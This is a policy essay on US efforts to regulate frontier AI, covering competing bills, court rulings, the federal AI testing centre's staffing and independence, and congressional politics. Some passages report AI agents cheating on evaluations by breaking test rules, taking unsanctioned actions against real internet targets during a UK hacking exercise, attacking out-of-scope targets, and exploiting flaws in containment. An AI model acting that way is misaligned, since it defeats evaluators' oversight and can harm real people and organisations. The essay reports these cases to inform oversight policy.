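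The sponsors seem to have noticed a similar problem with their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office dated September 3, defined it as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). In the Cybernews poll, more than a fifth of researchers thought that AI could already match well-trained people at a wide range of tasks. Under the earlier wording, some of them could have testified that companies were already breaking the law.

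Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated in Congress in October, would let the government block a model because of the harm it is expected to cause. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the government could do this only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework had also listed AI that speeds up AI development as a catastrophic risk, but the draft would not let the government block a model for that reason. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused damage on this scale. The government would therefore almost always be acting on a prediction, the kind of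 judgment on which experts disagree most.

A lot depends on whether officials must prove a risk or prove the harm itself. Suppose the most worried government expert sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster. If the legal test is whether the disaster will probably happen, a judge has to allow the model, even if the judge fully believes the expert. The government can win if it has to prove only that there is a serious risk.

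The US Clean Air Act allowed limits on fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, but scientists disagreed about how much leaded petrol contributed to the lead in people's blood. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a divided appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could act on a significant risk without first proving harm. Congress wrote a similar standard into the Act a year later. An AI statute should say from the start that the regulator can act on a significant risk, because another court might require proof of harm.

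### Legal limits on a new agency

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* affects how much an agency can do with vague words. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates the older approach with a case about electric motors. The Energy Department had set efficiency standards for motors of up to 3 horsepower, under a statute on "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. After *Loper Bright*, the court would itself look for the best reading of "small", and would consider the department's view only as far as it found that view persuasive.

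This affects a new regulator more than an established one, because the Supreme Court left earlier rulings in agencies' favour standing. An established regulator can still rely on the cases it has won, but an AI agency would have none, and companies could challenge each vague term in its first rules. The institute proposes that Congress expressly give the agency discretion to define terms such as "frontier model". A court would then decide only whether the definition fell within that discretion, an approach the institute thinks both liberal and conservative judges would accept.

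*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still defer considerably to agencies on technical facts. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would have found the other side more convincing. A regulator with a divided staff can therefore lawfully choose one side's view if it explains why. This deference applies only when the agency makes the decision, so if a statute gives the decision to a judge, the judge has to weigh the expert opinions.

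*West Virginia v. EPA* rested on the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorisation for the largest decisions. The doctrine mostly affects agencies that stretch old statutes. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court ended a nationwide pandemic ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had based on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease. An AI agency with a new statute would be in a stronger position, provided Congress spelled out the largest powers. A general duty to "promote safe AI" wouldn't support a licensing system, but a ban on releasing covered models without approval would.

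Rulemaking is slow even when nobody doubts the agency's authority. The White House reviews important drafts before publication, normally for up to 90 days. The comment period usually lasts another 30 to 60 days, the agency has to answer the significant comments, and the final rule generally can't take effect until 30 days after publication. The 16 rules that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, calls the constraints on rulemaking the largest obstacle to a system of government approval for AI.

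Unlike an established regulator, a new agency has no existing rules to enforce during those years. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for the first rules therefore looks optimistic. Congress could help by writing a few basic duties into the statute, with a starting date, and by letting the agency issue temporary rules before taking comments.

Congress can do much less to protect the agency's leaders. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two FTC commissioners he removed in 2025. The administration did not accuse her of misconduct or neglect but said her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that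 had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. The new ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains, and almost any AI regulator would exercise such power. The Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence in a separate case the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), but an AI agency would struggle to argue that it resembles a central bank.

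After *Slaughter*, discretion Congress gives an AI commission effectively goes to the president. Congress can still require Senate confirmation, published reasons, or approval from a judge, whom the president can't dismiss.

Large fines would probably also involve the courts. Accounting Today places *Slaughter* in a line of decisions against regulators, including one that limited their use of in-house judges. That decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), gave defendants the right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud.

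### When the agency is absent, late or unsure

Even a well-drafted statute will leave periods when the regulator hasn't opened, has fallen behind or can't decide. Three current proposals handle those periods very differently.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) would immediately pause development of covered AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, a company would need a charter and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before deployment.

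People who recklessly violate certain provisions of the bill could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' September 3 summary also promised a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve.

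*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the pause by citing the companies' own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or delay work if the technology outran their safeguards, and the sponsors don't believe the companies have taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. A compulsory pause would also give the richest companies in the field a reason to want the regulator open quickly. The usual objection, which Casar acknowledged hearing from people in the industry, is that a domestic pause without an international agreement would leave foreign developers free to continue.

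The condition for ending the pause is at least as serious a problem. The pause lasts until the office is "fully staffed", so a president could prolong it by leaving jobs vacant or end it early by declaring a small office fully staffed. If the statute doesn't define the phrase, a judge will have to. Taken literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would also stop a developer from repairing a dangerous one, so the pause needs an exception for safety fixes.

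The American AI Security Act, from Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let a developer deploy a model if the government failed to finish reviewing it on time. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would review covered models for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would submit the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment before first release, and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

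Letting a company release its model if the regulator misses the review deadline protects companies from a slow or hostile reviewer and gives officials a reason to hire enough testers. But it also means a model can reach the market before its review is finished, whereas a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a deadline. Two or three large releases in the same month could be enough to make the regulator miss one.

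Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only by winning in court. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours. Only the department could act on the report, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The draft bars every other federal agency from suspending the model.

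Anthropic has an interest in how these powers are written, since in June Commerce made it shut down two models by sending a letter, without going to a judge. A judge would at least have asked Commerce for the evidence missing from the letter. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

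### One model, two experts, three laws

An invented case illustrates the differences. A developer with $2 billion a year in AI revenue finishes training a model on day 0, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and plans to release it on day 10. One government expert estimates a 10 percent chance that criminals will use it to black out a regional power grid, causing $10 billion in losses. A colleague puts the chance at 0.5 percent. Each day of delay costs the developer and its customers a combined $10 million.

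We assume that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes effect on day 0, and that its new department opens a year later, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did, and then makes its rules in 180 days. For the American AI Security Act, we assume that Commerce's regulations are already in force and cover the model. The court dates under Anthropic's draft are guesses.

| Day | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
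|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pause begins | The developer gives the NSA the model and its test results | An outside evaluator examines the model |
| 7 | Pause continues | NSA testing continues | The evaluator, having found an imminent risk on day 4, reports it to Commerce |
| 10 | The developer misses its release date | The developer misses its release date | Commerce went to court on day 9, but the judge hasn't ruled, so the developer releases the model |
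| 20 | Pause continues | NSA testing continues | The judge hears both experts and rules |
| 30 | Pause continues | The experts still disagree, and the NSA takes its extension | The model is on the market or off it, depending on the ruling |
| 60 | Pause continues | The NSA issues recommendations, or its time runs out and the developer may release the model | No change |
| 545 | The department has staff and rules, and the developer can apply for a charter and approval | No change | No change |

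Preventing the blackout is worth $1 billion to the worried expert (10 percent of $10 billion) and $50 million to the calmer one. Delay costs $10 million a day, so if it removes the danger completely, the worried expert should accept up to 100 days and the calmer one up to five.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would delay the model by at least 535 days, costing the developer and its customers at least $5.35 billion. The public would face no risk from the model during that time. Neither expert would think the delay worthwhile to prevent a $10 billion blackout, but Sanders and Casar are worried about much larger disasters. The delay would be worth its cost if the possible loss were more than $53.5 billion on the worried expert's odds, or about $1.07 trillion on the calmer expert's. The pause would apply to every covered model, which multiplies both its costs and the risks it avoids.

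Suppose the NSA's leaders, acting under the American AI Security Act, side with the worried expert and recommend a fix that takes 20 days. The developer releases the model on day 80. The 70-day delay costs $700 million, which is well worth it on the worried expert's estimate but far too much on the colleague's. If the leaders can't decide by day 60, the developer has lost $500 million and the public still faces the whole risk. That outcome is worse than releasing the model on day 10, unless the testers learned something useful or the developer made repairs while it waited. Indecision is most likely when the experts are evenly divided.

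Under Anthropic's draft, the developer loses nothing before the ruling, and the public bears the risk for at least ten days unless the judge issues a temporary order sooner. A judge who did so would have very little time to understand the evidence. The developer's lawyers would certainly call the less worried expert as a witness, so Commerce would have to argue against its own colleague. If the judge wrongly refuses the order, the model stays on the market and anyone it harms bears the loss. If the judge grants the order, the developer can switch the model off only if it has kept control of the weights, because no court order could recall weights it had already published.

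Anthropic's scheme would work better if the developer automatically had to hold the model back once Commerce went to court, until the court ruled. This would delay the release by ten days at a cost of $100 million, which is more than the calmer expert's estimate justifies but a tenth of what the worried expert's estimate justifies. The FRONTIER Act's provisional emergency order would do something similar, though the commerce secretary would issue it without going to a judge first. The American AI Security Act should instead require a named official to accept or reject the experts' concerns in writing by day 60. The official might still miss the deadline, but everyone would know who had failed to decide.

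### How much Congress should decide itself

The case for detailed statutes has been stronger since *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*. If Congress writes the thresholds, triggers and deadlines itself, companies have fewer vague terms to contest in court. A president also has less room to punish one developer and spare another, and companies can learn what the law requires before they spend a billion dollars on training.

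Congress knows little about next year's models and rarely returns to a subject quickly, so a statute that fixed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2027 might miss the most dangerous models of 2029. A very exact definition also makes it easier for developers to avoid the law by staying just below the threshold.

Supporters of broad delegation, in which the legislature leaves most decisions to the agency, argue that agencies can act faster and have more expertise. Justice Elena Kagan raised AI at the *Loper Bright* hearing because she worried that weaker agencies would leave the government unable to meet the challenges AI poses. Broad delegation is still lawful. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept its long-standing rule that Congress may delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

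An agency can use discretion to loosen rules as easily as to tighten them. A secretary free to adjust the 10^25 threshold every year could raise it to 10^30 and exempt the whole industry. Congress could limit this by setting a range for the threshold, or by requiring the agency to publish which existing models each change would exempt.

Legislators should probably settle the disagreements that are largely about values: which harms count, how much risk justifies a restriction, and whether developers must wait while officials are undecided. They should probably let the agency choose the tests and update the computing threshold, because those depend on facts that change every few months.

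An expiry date is another way to keep a detailed law current. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft carried penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but its transparency and auditing requirements would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The deadline would force Congress to review the rules, but if Congress were deadlocked that year, the requirements would disappear. It would be safer to keep the requirements in force until Congress replaced them, and to make the agency report on what had become outdated.

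## Building the staff, budget and access to judge the evidence

A statute can let an agency choose its own tests, but the agency still needs staff who can run them. Without such staff, officials have to rely on a developer's claims about what its model can do, or choose which outside expert to believe.

### Checking a company's claim

In spring 2026, the British testing institute UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Officials need a statistician to help them interpret a result like this. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, so a rival model that succeeded three times wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous.

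Someone also has to read what the model did during a test. UK AISI reviews the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand, because models sometimes reach the answer by breaking the test's rules. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model can also get the right result through a bad process. Sayash Kapoor gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight, in a story La Nación also ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists can miss a huge mistake the agent made while booking it.

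Tests use a lot of computing power. AI agents can solve harder problems when they have more of it, and UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on it changed both the measured ability of models and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. A tester who can't afford enough computing power will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do.

The tester needs access to the model before its release, preferably along with a second version that has its safeguards switched off. Without the second version, it is hard to tell whether the model can't plan an attack or is only refusing to, and a criminal may find a way around a refusal.

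Some of the knowledge needed to judge the evidence is secret. The US testing centre leads only "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the June executive order gave the classified tests to the NSA. The civilian staff with the most experience testing new models therefore need a routine way to work with the people who know which details about weapons matter.

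Sooner or later an evaluator will also find something its own government would rather not publish. The Pentagon office that reviews new weapons must by law post its annual reports online, but it put them behind a Defense Department login, as Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered reductions that cost the office about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern may be real, but some of the material had been public for years. A legal duty to publish isn't enough if a department head can shrink the office or ignore the duty.

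### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. Its job was to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Cooper (2024) reports in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* that the commerce secretary put Paul Christiano in charge of AI safety there in April 2024. By the end of 2024, the institute and UK AISI had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

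No statute established the institute, so the next administration could change it freely. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, most of them recent hires, expected to lose their jobs. This particularly threatened the institute, which was barely a year old. The head of one advocacy group told Fortune (2025) that the cuts, if confirmed, would severely damage the government's capacity to research AI safety.

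On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It would negotiate voluntary agreements with developers, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) pointed out that the earlier institute was also supposed to work with academics and civil society. An office that defends American companies against foreign regulators may find it awkward to announce that one of their models is dangerous.

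The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the job and lost it after four days because of his ties to the company, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks, but in November the director of NIST was still running the centre as well as NIST.

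Removing Burns probably did more harm than four days of confusion. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them. If they can lose the job because the White House quarrels with their former employer, the best candidates have a good reason not to apply.

The centre also lost much of its freedom to publish. It had held testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden years, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These covered tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried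 out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported both instructions in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The halt was partial. On July 17 CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which it judged the Chinese model's overall capabilities to be similar to those of a GPT model released seven months earlier. It also published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Two reports are limited evidence, but they suggest that CAISI could still publish findings about foreign models when it couldn't do so about American ones.

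By October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. One advises developers to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The definition excludes cases where a hacker tricked the agent into acting. Congress could use this definition in a reporting law, although it might want to include those cases.

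The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In June, Trahan's office put the figure at $15 million, but AP and Roll Call also report $10 million.

### The request to report to the White House

According to an AP story that PBS News carried on November 8 (*AP sources*, 2026), CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not name. AP relied on two former government officials who knew about the conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

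Critics worry that political officials could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Informal reporting makes such interference harder to trace. Formal reporting normally leaves a record of memos and names, so a congressional committee can later find out who changed a conclusion. If the findings are passed on in phone calls and meetings, the committee may never learn that an earlier version existed.

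Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models gives this argument some support. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Technical staff with direct access to the White House might at least have been heard.

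CAISSI had little legal independence to lose. AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the president can dismiss the department's secretary at any time. CAISSI may be losing the customary distance between technical and political staff, which matters mainly when the technical staff have bad news.

The centre could gain influence and lose independence at the same time, since a president may listen more closely to testers who are less free to speak in public. A critical CAISI report on an American company's model would be good evidence that the centre had kept its independence. The halt in June and the removal of Burns support the worry about independence more than the hope of influence.

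### The House bill

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, Representative Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

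Obernolte himself called the money "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody could yet know the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

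A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre or quietly change its job. But it would not guarantee the centre's staffing, since the Pentagon's weapons testers had a statute and still lost most of their staff. The bill would be stronger if it set a minimum budget for several years and a deadline for publishing each assessment, with a classified annex where necessary.

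### What UK AISI can find and cannot order

UK AISI also dates from 2023 and depends on developers' cooperation, but it is much larger. AP puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, Bullock (2026) puts it at a tenth, and Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. These ratios imply a UK AISI budget of between $60 million and $100 million. The estimates may differ because they cover different years or treat research grants differently. By any of them, UK AISI has considerably more money per employee, which it can spend on computing and outside research.

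The money seems to have bought better access and results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The British institute also has better connections within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

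An evaluation in July 2026 shows how much such a tester can discover. UK AISI gave several AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with a list of systems they were not to touch. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Neither model was in a configuration the public could buy.

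The developers might not have found this on their own for some time. UK AISI told OpenAI about it on August 3, nine days after the evaluation began, and published an incident report. It then changed its test environment, which had let the agents reach real targets. The episode was a serious failure by the tester as well as a discovery about the models, so a government that expands its testing has to budget for containment too.

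UK AISI could not order either company to withdraw a model, retrain it or hand over records of similar behaviour elsewhere, and no British regulator had a duty to act on the finding. Companies often fix what the institute reports, and the UK government says these relationships help get weaknesses fixed before models are widely used. But a company could have released its model on schedule without fixing the problem and broken no rule.

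The same limit applied to OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and began releasing the model that day. On September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2 percent of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers had the model for more than three weeks before they could read the result. A regulator might have judged the safeguards good enough and allowed the release anyway, but nobody in Britain was required to make that decision.

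### How many reviewers a government needs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law covers 24 releases a year and each review takes eight people 30 days. The reviews take 720 days in total, so about two run at once on average (720 divided by 365), and the agency needs 16 reviewers. If six models arrive in one month, it needs 48.

An agency with only 16 reviewers could review just two of those six models at a time, finishing two on day 30, two on day 60 and the last two on day 90. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act allows at most 60 days, so the developers of the last two models could release them just as their reviews were starting.

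Hiring for the average workload leaves too few staff on some days, even in a normal year. If releases arrive at random and every review should start at once, a standard formula (the Poisson distribution) gives the share of days on which more models are waiting or under review than the staff could handle.

| Reviewers | Reviews they can run at once | Share of days with too many models |
|---|---|---|
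| 16 | 2 | 32% |
| 24 | 3 | 14% |
| 32 | 4 | 5% |
| 48 | 6 | 0.4% |

The real figures would probably be worse, because developers tend to respond to a rival's release with one of their own. Staff also take holidays, write standards and leave for other jobs.

If each reviewer costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, 32 reviewers would cost $9.6 million. That would use almost all of CAISSI's budget and leave hardly anything for computing. Forty-eight would cost $14.4 million, leaving only $5.6 million of the House bill's $20 million for everything else. These figures make Obernolte's $100 million look less extravagant. A staff of 48 is not unrealistic either, since UK AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

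Recruiting staff may be harder than securing the budget. The main federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, while Bullock notes that Meta has offered top researchers packages worth $1 billion or more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty".

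Short tours would bring in people who know the newest systems, but some would be evaluating a company they hoped to work for next, which is a familiar route to regulatory capture. The agency could bar them from reviewing a recent or likely employer, but with about five frontier developers, that would quickly complicate staffing. It would be better to have a permanent core of perhaps 24 to 32 reviewers and add visitors when several models arrive together. UK AISI could lend some help, but it would have the same models to review that month.

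### Capacity before heavy rules

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter think governments should build this kind of capacity before imposing heavy restrictions, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They start from the evidence dilemma, in which a government may do harm if it regulates too early or leave people exposed if it waits.

They believe a government can avoid most of this tradeoff by hiring good technical staff, requiring developers to report important information, protecting whistleblowers and improving security at the laboratories, none of which slows research much. The government can then regulate competently if the danger grows, and will have wasted relatively little if it doesn't. This is similar to the case for inexpensive measures under uncertainty, but trained staff also help the government make its next decision better.

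Bullock acknowledges that libertarians will dislike the plan. An agency able to regulate may start to see reasons to do so everywhere, and he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. He replies that rapid progress in AI research could make public demand for regulation surge, and that companies might then prefer a government that can regulate competently. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models makes his argument more convincing.

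The more damaging objection is that capacity without legal power lasts only as long as companies and presidents want it to. A developer that expects a bad result can limit the testers' access, and is most likely to do so when the test matters most. A president can remove the director or stop the reports, and both happened at CAISI within three months. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

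This is a strong objection to relying on CAISSI as it stands, but a weaker one to Bullock and Winter's full strategy. They put two binding rules, reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, at the top of their list. CAISSI has the testers without those rules, so its troubles are weak evidence of how the full strategy would work.

Under their strategy, somebody must still decide when to introduce stricter rules, and experts will disagree about that too. Good staff would help with the facts, but a government could postpone the decision indefinitely because no official would have a duty to make it. A law could address this by requiring the agency to publish a yearly judgement on whether its existing powers are enough, along with any dissenting views from its staff.

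Congress could pass a fairly short law, before it agrees on licensing, that gives CAISI's testers a right to examine covered models before release, funding for several years, and a duty to publish their findings. Given what happened at the Pentagon, the law should also let outsiders sue for the reports if CAISI doesn't publish them, as people already can when an agency refuses a freedom-of-information request.

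## Getting a law through the US Congress

Even a law about voluntary AI testing, a much smaller step than creating a regulator, is hard to pass. In 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, usually a sign that few members object. The bill would authorise the government's testing centre to develop voluntary guidance and benchmarks. It never became law, and two Democrats and two Republicans reintroduced it in February 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

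### Votes and money

The head of the FDA can assign staff to a new question about a medicine the day it arises, using powers that Congress granted long ago and doesn't need to renew. Frontier AI has no regulator unless Congress acts, so opponents of regulation only need to block a bill at one of several points.

A committee chair has to take up the bill, both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president can veto it. In the Senate, 41 members can block most legislation (Vanguard, *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge*, 2026). Once the bill becomes law, Congress must vote separately each year to fund the agency.

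Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including independents who sit with them. The table assumes every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
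| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Some Democrats want to weaken the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block a bill. They would then no longer need the votes of four Republican senators, but they would still need President Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto.

Congress has two ways to make this easier, though both have drawbacks. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, which would probably rule out a licensing system. The defence bill is more promising because Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely veto it. In November, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on chip exports to this year's defence bill. Adding an AI regulator to a later defence bill would still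 require a deal between the parties, but the president would have a reason not to veto the bill.

### Many committees with a claim

Congressional committees often gain jurisdiction over a subject by overseeing the agency that handles it. A House bill about the FDA's powers over drugs normally goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees the FDA. No agency is responsible for frontier AI, so several committees can reasonably claim jurisdiction over it.

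The House Energy and Commerce Committee describes its jurisdiction as the "broadest" of any authorizing committee in Congress. It held a hearing on AI and biological threats in December 2025 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, 2025). The House Science Committee oversees federal research agencies and approved the bill to put CAISI into law. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

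In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has a strong claim to jurisdiction over AI, but a subcommittee on disaster management is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December. Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour.

These claims matter because a committee chair decides which bills reach a vote, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) points out. A chair who gives up jurisdiction over AI loses that power over AI bills, along with the hearings, the publicity and much of the influence over a new agency.

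In December 2025, House Democrats avoided choosing between committees when their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a party commission on AI. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the top Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, both became co-chairs because they held those posts (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025). Avoiding the choice was easy because the commission couldn't pass a bill. Jeffries is set to become Speaker in January, when he could send a bill to both committees with a deadline for each, which would limit how long either chair could hold it up.

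### The dispute over a select committee

A select committee is a panel that one chamber sets up for a particular subject. By February 2025, Jay Obernolte was asking for a House select committee on AI, Axios (2025) reported. In September 2026, two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, asked for one in the Senate.

Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Luján thought task forces and caucuses had taught lawmakers about AI but couldn't replace a lasting institution with its own expertise. His proposed committee would hold hearings and recommend policy but leave existing committees' work in place.

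In November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead Senate Democrats, proposing a select committee. He withheld his endorsement while he pressed for a "day one plan" on AI. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

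Van Hollen supported the idea but called for a joint committee, which would normally include members of both chambers. A joint committee could save the House and Senate from holding duplicate hearings, though both would have to agree to create one. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea.

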